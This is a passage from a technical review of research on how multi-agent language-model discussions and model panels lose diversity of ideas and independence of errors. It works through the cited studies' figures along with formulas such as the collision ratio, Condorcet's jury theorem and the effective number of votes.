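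The second is training on other models' outputs, a practice that is documented for open models. Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data, for example, include answers from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Such training should pass the favourites of one company's model on to another's, but Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of each model's own answers, not whether Olmo 3 became more like the models whose answers it was trained on.

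The third is similar preference data. Zephyr's developers used a public collection called UltraFeedback. Hamilton and Mimno found stories from this collection in Olmo 3's post-training data, and 13.8 percent of those stories contained one of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably learned from the preference data that contain these words. For the commercial models this is conjecture, because the companies don't publish their data.

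Companies could also arrive at the same favourites with separate preference data if their raters share the bias towards familiar text. Sharpening makes models agree more only when they already favour the same answers. Suppose two models choose among three ideas, one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the other with 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. They make the same choice 36 percent of the time, and cubing both distributions to sharpen them raises this to 47 percent. But if the second model has a different favourite, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, cubing lowers agreement from 34 to 27 percent. Sharpening may also help to explain individual habits, such as the name Tiber, which is the most frequent in stories by Google's Gemma 3 but not in those of the other families.

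### Models that vary too much

Training doesn't always leave a model with too little variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with a target distribution, such as the answers that people gave to the same question. Let C be the chance that two separate draws from a distribution match, or their expected similarity if the answers can be partly alike. The collision ratio is

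R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more often than it would if it sampled from the target distribution, and below 1 means less often. With a target of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cubed distribution has a ratio of 0.64 / 0.38, or 1.7. A model that chose each idea a third of the time would have a ratio of 0.88, so its answers would be too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with two to four billion parameters. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers varied much less than the respondents' did. On programming problems, where the models were compared with accepted human solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote programs that varied more in structure than people's did.

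Some of this extra variety may be mistakes, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable by the analysis software. The result still contradicts the idea that every post-trained model is too repetitive for every purpose. The right amount of variety depends on the purpose, since the same number of different programs could be too few for a group searching for new methods and too many for one that should imitate ordinary programmers.

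There is also a mathematical limit on how far learning from examples can distort variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target, model)

where KL is the divergence that next-word prediction and instruction tuning reduce when their examples come from the target. If it falls to 0.01, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1. Additional training on human answers did move the models' ratios towards 1, from above on the surveys and from both sides on the programming problems. The bound doesn't cover preference optimisation or rewards for correct answers, because those stages aim at a different distribution from the one that produced the examples.

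## What discussion does to the variety of viewpoints

A narrow question and a model that strongly favours certain answers both cause repetition before any agent has read another's message. To find out what discussion adds, a researcher needs to compare the agents' answers after discussion with their answers beforehand, or with those of other groups that never talk.

### Creative tasks with and without debate

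*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of answers with and without debate. The researchers gave five copies of one model a creative task, such as proposing a scientific idea from a single keyword or solving a practical problem with a few household objects. In one condition, the copies answered separately and the same model picked the best answer. In the other, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own twice before the model picked. The researchers ran each condition 15 times per task and calculated the Vendi score of the chosen answers in sets of five, so the highest possible score is 5. The table gives the scores for both conditions.

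| Model | Scientific ideas | Argumentative essays | Practical problems | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.13 → 2.72 | 1.69 → 1.51 | 1.80 → 1.72 | 2.58 → 2.44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.58 → 2.47 | 1.54 → 1.47 | 1.52 → 1.48 | 2.21 → 2.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.66 → 2.44 | 1.72 → 1.68 | 1.66 → 1.60 | 2.61 → 2.58 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.79 → 2.69 | 1.57 → 1.56 | 1.62 → 1.59 | 2.19 → 1.99 |

Debate lowered the score in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by about 5 percent on average and 13 percent at most. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated measurements, but nearly all are in the same direction. The selection step can't explain the differences, because both conditions include it.

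Longer debates reduce variety more. With Qwen3 8B, going from one round to five lowered the variety score for scientific ideas from 2.54 to 2.38, while a separate judge's quality rating rose from 69.9 to 78.0. Larger groups also lost slightly more variety, with scores of 2.54 for three agents and 2.42 for seven.

The instructions probably contributed to the loss of variety. In every round, each agent was told to combine the best elements of the other ideas and build its new answer on that synthesis. An agent that follows these instructions has to move towards the others, so the loss might be smaller if agents weren't told to synthesize.

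Debate also reduced variety in a group of five models from different developers. The group scored 3.41 on scientific ideas without debate and 3.29 with it. On practical problems, the scores were 2.89 and 2.63. Even after debating, this mixed group was more varied than any single-model group in the table.

### Agreement within a session and similarity between sessions

Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that when the agents within each session become more alike, the final answers of separate sessions must become more alike too. The proof has a gap, because it shows that each session's answer comes from a narrow pool but only assumes that the pools of different sessions are similar. The agents could agree on a different idea in each session.

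Suppose a model proposes idea A, B or C for a task, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three agents speak in turn, and the second and third always adopt the first speaker's idea. Every session ends in complete agreement, but its result is a single draw from the model's distribution. Two sessions reach the same idea with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which is also the probability for two agents who don't discuss the task.

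Now suppose the three agents first answer separately and then all adopt the most common idea, choosing at random if all three differ. Idea A wins 56 percent of the sessions, B wins 28 percent and C wins 16 percent, so two sessions match with probability 0.42. With five agents the probability is 0.46, and in very large groups A wins almost every time. Unlike following whoever speaks first, following the majority makes sessions more alike, because the majority usually holds the model's favourite idea.

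One of Nguyen and colleagues' additional tests fits this pattern. When agents spoke one after another and read what earlier speakers had just written, Qwen3 8B scored 2.54 on scientific ideas and 1.52 on practical problems, almost the same as without debate. The lower scores in the table come from debates where all agents revised at once. The differences are small, so this is weak support.

### Ten thousand research proposals

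Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of discussion. In most settings, three agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 discussed one of 20 machine-learning topics for four rounds and then produced a research proposal. Each setting had 50 sessions per topic, which yielded 1,000 proposals. The whole study covered more than 10,000 proposals.

The main comparison concerns personas, which are descriptions of the people the agents should play. The table gives the Vendi score for all topics pooled, the average score within a topic, and two quality ratings out of ten from another instance of DeepSeek-V3.

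| Group | Vendi score, topics pooled | Vendi score within a topic | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
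| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety and that the students' extra variety lowers quality only slightly. The pooled scores fit this conclusion poorly. Groups with an explicit leader ranked second on those scores, although the main text says they collapsed almost as badly as the interdisciplinary experts.

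The experts' low score has a simpler possible explanation. The instructions gave every interdisciplinary group the same three fields, so even a discussion of reinforcement learning included a biologist and a medical researcher. The most frequent words in these groups' proposal titles include "clinical", "biological" and "bio-inspired". Their 924 titles contain only 729 different words, while the student groups' 632 titles contain 958. If the roles pull all 20 topics towards biomedicine, the pooled score falls even when no agent defers to another.

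Scores within a topic avoid most of this problem. On that measure the experts were 20 percent less varied than the students, compared with 42 percent on the pooled measure. But the figures for senior researchers without roles conflict. One appendix implies a score of 1.66, the lowest of the five groups, while others give 3.09, the highest. The 1.66 may be a labelling error, since Chen and colleagues report the same score elsewhere for a different model, GPT-5.1. In a further test without a leader, agents in senior roles averaged 3.02 and agents in junior roles 2.89. Comparing proposals on the same topic therefore doesn't support the advantage of junior personas.

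### Leaders, group size and separate first drafts

A comparison of leader-led groups with groups of senior researchers provides better evidence on authority. At each of three temperatures, the leader-led groups were 18 to 26 percent less varied within a topic. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned one collaborator the applications of brain imaging and the other its limitations, and the final title combined the leader's themes. By contrast, a student discussing causal reasoning began by asking how to check a causal model whose true structure is unknown.

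Collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61 percent of the leader-led sessions and with open disagreement in fewer than 1 percent. Their instructions were to follow the leader's assignments, so these figures mostly show that they complied, and don't show that a model defers to authority without being asked.

In the same experiment, both kinds of group were less varied at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.3 or 1.0, which is hard to explain by randomness in sampling. The sessions at 0.7 came from the original study and the others from later runs, so something else may have changed between them. The gap between the two batches is 0.3 to 0.5 points, as large as several of the differences that Chen and colleagues interpret, which is a reason for caution about the size of these effects.

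Group size had little effect on the variety of proposals. The Vendi score rose only 7 percent, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Chen and colleagues divided the score by the number of agents and interpret the fall in this ratio, from 1.03 to 0.47, as growing overlap between agents. However, the score describes 50 proposals from 50 separate sessions, and each session produces one proposal whatever the size of the group. Since the score itself rose, the ratio fell only because it was divided by a larger number of agents.

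Chen and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping agents apart. In the nominal group technique, which comes from research on human meetings, agents write their first contributions alone and then discuss them. In the other procedure, the program divides the agents into random subgroups each round, and each agent sees only its own subgroup's messages. The nominal group technique produced the most varied contributions at the start of a session. Subgroups produced a burst of variety midway and the most critical replies later. The researchers therefore recommend both.

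The scores for the final proposals are evidence against separate first drafts. Groups of senior researchers scored 2.67 with separate drafts and 3.13 when everyone could read the whole discussion from the start, and separate drafts scored lower on all 20 topics. Student groups scored about the same either way, and GPT-5.1 scored 2.53 with separate drafts and 2.82 with the full history. Groups with separate drafts may settle on an idea that several drafts share, which is probably the one the model produces most often, while groups that speak in turn may follow a chance remark by the first speaker. This explanation is a guess, because the procedures also differ in when the leader joins. Speaking in turn does not always help, since another version of sequential discussion gave GPT-5.1 its lowest score, 1.66.

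### How a session can spread out while results stay alike

The sample titles from the interdisciplinary groups show how contributions can grow less alike within a session while separate sessions end with similar proposals. Three of the five titles on neuroscience begin with "Multi-Scale" and concern synaptic plasticity, the way connections between nerve cells change. If each session settled on this subject in its first round, one agent might then turn to molecular data, another to clinical use and the third to the design of the neural network. Their messages would have less in common than their opening statements did, but they would all add detail to the same plan, and the next session would produce a similar one.

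The changes from round to round support this account. The average position of a group's messages moved less in each successive round, while the messages spread further around that average.

The type of task may also matter. Chen and colleagues compared physics, policy, creative writing and AI research under one baseline procedure. Responses varied least in physics and policy and most in AI research, which had a Vendi score above 2.6. The researchers suggest that tasks requiring both rigour and imagination push agents into early agreement. But they varied the structure of discussion only for AI research, so the comparison measures how much responses differ in each field, not how much discussion narrows them. They caution that their findings on structure may not apply to the other fields.

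### Whether the interaction or the model is to blame

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to how agents interact, not to the model. But they also write that GPT-5.1 tends to stay within the same narrow range under every persona and structure they tried. If that is right, the model would be the main cause for GPT-5.1.

Their scores contradict this description of GPT-5.1. Its agents scored 1.66, 2.53 or 2.82 as interdisciplinary experts, depending on the form of discussion, and 2.87 as students, slightly above DeepSeek-V3's 2.76. The same model can produce quite different amounts of variety.

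The comparison that makes GPT-5.1 look especially narrow is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues report that it was 46 percent less varied than DeepSeek-V3 in interdisciplinary groups, scoring 1.66 against 3.09. But elsewhere they give 3.09 as the score for senior researchers without roles and 2.20 as the score for interdisciplinary experts. If 2.20 is the correct score for the comparison, GPT-5.1 was about 25 percent less varied.

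This evidence supports the claim that the structure of a discussion matters, but it doesn't show that interaction causes most of the repetition. Every group in these comparisons held a discussion, so the comparisons don't show how much variety the agents would have had without one. The groups differed in their instructions as well as in who read whose messages.

Changing the models also has a clear effect. Student groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, student groups did not improve, but groups of interdisciplinary experts rose from 2.20 to 2.94.

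Compared with Nguyen and colleagues' control without debate, debate removed about 5 percent of the variety on average. The choice of model made a larger difference. Without debate, the variety score for scientific ideas was 3.13 for Llama 3.2 3B and 2.58 for Qwen3 8B. At least in those creative tasks, most of the similarity between sessions was there before the agents talked.

### Opinions before and after discussion

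In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) followed individual agents through a debate. Groups of two or three discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Each agent first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a short statement of its position. The agents then replied to one another for four or five turns. With every reply, an agent reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering and privately recorded its current option. Some turns included a friendly instruction to seek common ground, some included a hostile instruction to stress-test each position, and some included neither.

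The agreement that agents reported depended heavily on the tone they were told to use. Depending on the group, they strongly agreed in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies, 65 to 92 percent of replies written without any instruction on tone, and 10 to 19 percent of hostile replies. Even so, only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement. Another model, which read the replies without these labels, assigned the same level of agreement in 82 to 92 percent of cases, so the difference was visible in the text.

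Changing the tone from friendly to hostile reduced strong agreement most among copies of one model, but it rarely made them disagree. The share of replies expressing strong agreement fell by 76 percentage points in pairs of copies and by 61 points in pairs of models from different developers. The copies mostly moved to qualified agreement. They reported mild disagreement in only 12 percent of hostile replies, compared with 44 percent for models from different developers.

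Qian found that agents ended with the same option they started with in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of cases. In one hostile exchange about university education, an agent accepted two criticisms of its reasons and revised its statement but kept its answer. Frequent agreement or argument in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that an agent changed its position.

The stable answers don't show that agents resist persuasion, because many agents probably agreed from the start. Suppose that in 90 percent of the comparisons the agents already shared an answer and none of them switched. An overall switching rate of 5 percent would then mean that half of the agents that disagreed had changed their answer. The switching rate among agents that initially disagreed would be more informative.

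Reasons can also change while the answer stays the same. Qian tested two open models, measuring how strongly an agent endorsed its earlier statement after reading either a peer's criticism or neutral filler of about the same length. With Qwen3.8-27B, criticism lowered the most probable rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. The other model, Inkling, rarely changed its ratings. A viewpoint includes its main reason, so counting only the options agents choose may miss some of the influence.

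*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that agents' views moved slightly further apart during discussion. Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, where members of the public debate a policy and make recommendations. Before and after two rounds of discussion, each agent rated statements about the topic and ranked the possible policies. The average distance between agents' answers rose from about 6.5 to between 6.8 and 6.9. Among people in the real assemblies, it fell from 18.8 to 17.6.

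The agents started with only a third as much variety as the people, so they had little to lose. This is partly due to the design, since most groups consisted of five copies with the same instructions at a temperature of zero, which leaves almost nothing to distinguish one agent from another. Groups that combined model families started at about 9.5. With such small initial differences, almost any variation in the later prompts could increase them, so the rise doesn't show that discussion produced new viewpoints.

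### How agents pull one another towards an answer

In a standard debate, the agents' prompts become more alike after the first round. With three agents, each receives the question and the same three answers, its own and the other two, in a different arrangement. If the agents all run on the same model, their output distributions then become more similar, whether or not any agent has made a persuasive argument. An early message can also set the subject for everyone. In Chen and colleagues' leader-led sessions, later messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's message in student sessions.

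A majority can also sway the other agents, an effect that Estornell and Liu analysed mathematically in 2024. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) summarises their results as showing that agents in the minority tend to conform when most others give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Qian cites Estornell and Liu for the finding that debates among similar models can settle on a view that most of the models already share.

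A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose an agent is choosing between answers A and B and treats every message as separate evidence, which multiplies the odds in favour of the message's answer by r. After m_A messages for A and m_B for B,

odds of A after reading = odds of A before reading × r^(m_A − m_B)

If an agent favours B by three to one and each message for A triples the odds of A, two messages make it favour A by three to one, and four make it favour A by 27 to one. Shifting this far would be reasonable if the messages came from people who had worked independently. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second message for A may add hardly any evidence, even though the agent counts it in full. Once all agents give the same answer, every later round adds more messages for that answer and none against it.

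Wynn and colleagues report that agents do give up correct answers in this way. They ran two-round debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and asked each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". In a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents, the accuracy of the majority vote on a general knowledge test fell from 40 to 28 percent, below the 34 percent that a single Mistral agent scored. The group figure doesn't show which agents changed their answers, but the vote must have changed from right to wrong on many more questions than it changed from wrong to right.

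Agents influenced each other much less in other experiments. When three copies of GPT-4o-mini debated, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all three of Wynn and colleagues' tests. The newer models Qian tested also kept nearly all their answers. Influence may have been weaker because newer models are harder to sway, because opinion questions differ from factual ones, or because copies that already agree have no disagreement to resolve. These experiments can't distinguish between the three explanations.

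### What personas add to a discussion

Giving agents different roles should counteract these pressures, but the effect depends on what the roles specify. Nguyen and colleagues assigned five agents the roles of economist, psychologist, lawyer, doctor and historian. With Qwen3 8B, these roles restored the variety of final answers to roughly the level without debate, and to somewhat above it for argumentative essays. Within a session, the agents started further apart than agents without roles but converged at a similar rate.

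The researchers then replaced the professions with ways of thinking, such as looking for analogies or for hidden contradictions, and repeated these roles in every round. They also showed each agent only the two answers that differed most from its own. The score for scientific ideas rose to 3.04, compared with 2.47 for ordinary debate and 2.58 without debate. In a small check, human annotators judged the new method's answers to be more diverse for 35 of 40 tasks and usually saw no difference in quality. Each change also helped on its own, so at least part of the gain came from the new roles.

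Earlier research suggests that agents may not keep their assigned roles throughout a discussion. Flechtner's review cites Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who found that agents with assigned personas became more alike as they debated and drifted towards the model's usual opinions. The review also cites simulations of social groups that tended towards unanimity where real people remained divided. In Pai and colleagues' exchange about books and magazines, the roles affected the manner of the answers more than their content.

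Flechtner's pilot shows that personas can change content a great deal. He sorted the survey answers of real assembly members into five clusters per topic and described each cluster's values in an agent's instructions. The distance between agents before discussion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the 18.8 for people. A list of values specifies what an agent should prioritize, whereas the model falls back on its usual opinions when given only a profession such as "lawyer". The profiles may have exaggerated the differences because they describe what sets each cluster apart and leave out what its members share with everyone else.

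After discussion, these agents' ratings of the arguments had converged almost as much as people's, but their rankings of the policies had not converged as people's had. The pilot covered only 60 discussions on three topics. Its result resembles what Qian found with Qwen3.8-27B agents, which yielded somewhat on their reasons but kept their answers.

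## How many independent opinions a group of agents holds

A group that decides by majority vote gains accuracy only if its members make different mistakes. Nine agents that all fail on the same questions are no more accurate together than one of them alone. Most groups fall between this extreme and full independence, and the correlation between the agents' errors shows roughly where.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

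In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why a large jury can be more reliable than any of its members. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the conditions for his theorem. An odd number N of voters choose between two options, each voter is right with the same probability p above one half, and they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k)

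which rises with N and approaches one. If p is 0.7, the majority is right 78 percent of the time with three voters, 90 percent with nine and 98 percent with 25. If p is below one half, the effect reverses. Nine voters who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 27 percent of the time.

When there are more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough group of independent agents will almost certainly choose the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other single answer. For example, a 40 percent probability is enough if three wrong answers have 20 percent each.

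Copies of one model can meet the independence condition on each question and still fail it across a set of questions. Suppose a model always answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and is right 40 percent of the time on the other half. If two copies answer the same question separately, their answers are independent. Across the whole set, however, a mistake by one copy shows that the question is from the harder half, so another copy is more likely to get it wrong too.

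Each copy is right on 70 percent of these questions. A majority vote of nine copies gets all of the easy half right but only 27 percent of the difficult half, or 63 percent overall. The vote is less accurate than a single agent because it makes the model's usual mistake more likely on the difficult questions.

### The effective number of votes

Let X_i be 1 if agent i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between two agents' values over a set of questions:

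r = (P(both right) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, both agents are right 58 percent of the time, so r = (0.58 − 0.49) / 0.21 ≈ 0.43.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive the effective number of votes from r with a method that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Each X_i has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r p(1 − p). There are N variances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the share of correct votes has variance

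(1/N²) [N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) r p(1 − p)] = (p(1 − p)/N) × [1 + (N − 1) r]

With N_eff independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r. The table gives the effective number of votes for three correlations.

| Agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
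| 30 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.4, nine agents count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) ≈ 2.1 votes, and no number of agents can count as more than 2.5. To estimate what this does to accuracy, one can treat the share of correct votes as normally distributed. The probability of a correct majority is then about

Φ((p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p)/N_eff))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.7, this is about 0.90 for nine independent votes and 0.74 for 2.1. Even an unlimited number of agents with this correlation would reach only about 0.75.

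The effective number gives the exact variance of the vote share, but only a rough estimate of the majority's accuracy. In the example with easy and difficult questions, the approximation gives 73 percent and the true figure is 63 percent. Suppose instead that all nine agents cast one shared vote on a random 40 percent of questions, which is right with probability 0.7, and vote independently on the rest. The correlation is then 0.4, and the majority is right 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.90 ≈ 82 percent of the time. Anyone who has the right answers for a test set should therefore also measure the majority's accuracy directly.

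### Nine judges from seven model families

Many developers use panels of models to judge other models' responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. For these three sets, 100 people had labelled each question, and the most common label counted as the right answer. In RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

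To predict how independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when a given answer was right, separately for questions on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated the nine votes by drawing each one independently at these rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
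| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On the three sets with human labels, the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than predicted for independent judges. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, so the other eight judges added almost nothing to the best one. A panel may still be worth having when there is no answer key, because the user wouldn't know which judge is best.

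Changes in procedure made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Five judges already gave 1.96 effective votes on average. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11 percent of the gap to the prediction for independent judges. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21 percent on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

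Ambiguous questions may explain some of the shortfall, but they can't explain most of it. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, where the most common label isn't clearly right and several good judges could share a defensible reading. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours people because their majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

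These judges were different models, and copies of one model probably share more errors. The same formula, applied to the error correlations in the study of numerical estimates covered earlier, gives at most 1.1 independent votes for responses from one model and at most 1.7 for responses from different models.

### Thirty copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna studied larger groups. Their title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling measurements, published in 1913, showed that output per person fell as the group grew. The main experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard (four-option academic questions), GPQA (four-option graduate science questions) and GSM-Hard (numerical word problems).

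Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. It read the other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own previous answer in a second condition, and agents' answers to unrelated questions in a third, which served as a placebo. The table shows the results for 30 agents after the last revision. The effective number of answers uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas, and the last column applies the formula for effective votes to the correlation.

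| Test | What agents read | Effective number of answers | Correlation of correctness | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | Others' answers | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| MMLU-Hard | Own answer | 1.21 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| MMLU-Hard | Unrelated answers | 1.37 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| GPQA | Others' answers | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| GPQA | Own answer | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| GPQA | Unrelated answers | 1.76 | 0.66 | 1.49 |
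| GSM-Hard | Others' answers | 1.79 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| GSM-Hard | Own answer | 6.10 | 0.69 | 1.43 |
| GSM-Hard | Unrelated answers | 6.44 | 0.71 | 1.39 |

Thirty copies of a model were never equivalent to more than 1.5 independent votes. On the word problems, agents that didn't read one another's responses gave the equivalent of six different answers, but many of these were different wrong numbers, so the agents were still mostly right or wrong together.

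Most of this correlation existed before the discussion began. It was already 0.96 on MMLU-Hard and 0.92 on GPQA, which makes thirty copies equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent votes. Bertalanič and Fortuna's own measurements show that separately sampled answers are correlated over a set of questions. Their statement that such answers have a correlation of zero by construction is true only of repeated answers to one question.

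Their scaling law describes how the effective number changes with group size. It assumes that the correlation follows r = cN^(−β), so that

N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

As the group size N grows, the effective number levels off at 1/c if β is 0, grows roughly as N^β / c if β is between 0 and 1, and grows in proportion to N if β is 1 or more. Fits to the effective number of answers gave a β close to 0 for debate on all three tests. On the word problems, β was about 0.25 when agents did not read one another, so doubling a large group multiplied the effective number of answers by about 1.2.

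A law fitted to groups of two, three and five agents predicted the results for groups of seven to thirty with an average error of 5.5 percent, so a small trial can help in deciding how many agents to run. Assuming a constant correlation is simpler and worked nearly as well, with an error of 8.3 percent.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also model how influence raises agreement. If each peer that holds the group's most common answer converts a dissenting agent with probability a, then k peers over t rounds leave about (1 − a)^(kt) of the original disagreement. Reading two peers per round for six rounds should therefore have the same effect as reading four per round for three rounds. In groups of ten on the word problems, agreement differed by only about 0.03 between these two settings. On MMLU-Hard, however, agreement fell from about 0.97 to between 0.86 and 0.90 in most settings, whereas in the model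 it can only rise.

Reading other agents' answers didn't improve accuracy beyond what revision alone achieved. With 30 agents, debate scored 57.9 percent on MMLU-Hard, 26.4 on GSM-Hard and 31.8 on GPQA, while agents that reread only their own answers scored 58.7, 28.2 and 31.3. Accuracy on GSM-Hard started at about 10 percent, so comparing debate only with first answers would have made the gain from revision look like a gain from discussion.

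The researchers report even lower ceilings for stronger models. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, c reached 1.00 on MMLU-Hard. But the model answered 87 percent of the questions correctly on its own, and accurate agents agree because they are right. The effective number of answers therefore can't show whether stronger models share more of their errors.

### Three roles played by one model

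Copies of a model that are given different instructions may still err on the same questions. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, built a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions, an advocate looked for support, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. The agents judged separately, then read one another's arguments and judged again. A fixed rule combined their verdicts, mainly by majority. Ji tested the panel on 1,950 examples from six data sets.

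Across the data sets, the errors of the advocate and the expert correlated at 0.67 to 0.93, and those of the skeptic and the advocate at 0.29 to 0.98. Averaging the three correlations in each data set and applying the formula gives the three agents between 1.1 and 1.4 effective votes. The 0.98 comes from a data set in which each claim combined four statements. The panel rejected about 96 percent of the supported claims in that data set, so the agents made nearly all their mistakes together.

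Second-round arguments added little to the first-round arguments, and the median embedding distance between them was 0.07. However, on one data set the panel scored 83.6 percent when agents could read the earlier discussion and 78.8 percent when they could not, so reading it may help even when agents write little that is new.

The panel ranged from 8.5 points better to 4.4 points worse than a single GPT-5 mini agent. The panel used a different model, so this comparison doesn't measure how much debate contributed. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent, the 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

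Ji then used an automated search to rewrite the roles' instructions. Of 120 new examples, 49 remained wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. The best rewrite corrected seven examples, all of which the original panel had declined to give a verdict on. Rewriting seems to have changed how readily the panel gave a verdict, without giving the agents different knowledge.

### Information added by each response

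A vote counts only final answers, but agents can also contribute reasons. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measure contributions as information about the right answer. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z_i the i-th response. The uncertainty about the answer before any response is H(Y | X), which is 2 bits for four equally likely options. The information in n responses is a sum of what each one adds:

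I(Z_1, …, Z_n; Y | X) = Σ I(Z_i; Y | X, Z_1, …, Z_{i−1})

Each term is the further uncertainty that a response removes, given all the earlier responses. If the first response reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.2, its term is 0.8 bits. If the second response only rewords the first, its term is zero. The sum can't exceed H(Y | X), the uncertainty before any agent responds, however many agents there are.

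Yang and colleagues call each non-redundant source of information an effective channel. They prove that, on average, K channels leave at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty, where α is the chance that a channel reveals any given piece of evidence. With α = 0.3, two channels leave at most 49 percent and four leave at most 24 percent.

The proof assumes that the answer depends on independent pieces of evidence, and that every channel reveals each piece with the same probability, independently of the other channels. It therefore shows what independent sources can achieve, but not whether agents with different models or instructions are independent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may depend on one another in more complicated ways.

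The measure K* estimates the number of channels without requiring the right answers. It is the Vendi score of the responses under another name, so differences in wording also affect it.

The experiments tested three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on seven sets of questions. Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3 percent by voting and 65.5 percent after debate, averaged over the question sets and the three models. Two agents that differed in both model and instructions scored 67.7 and 67.9 percent. Larger groups of such agents peaked at about 77 percent.

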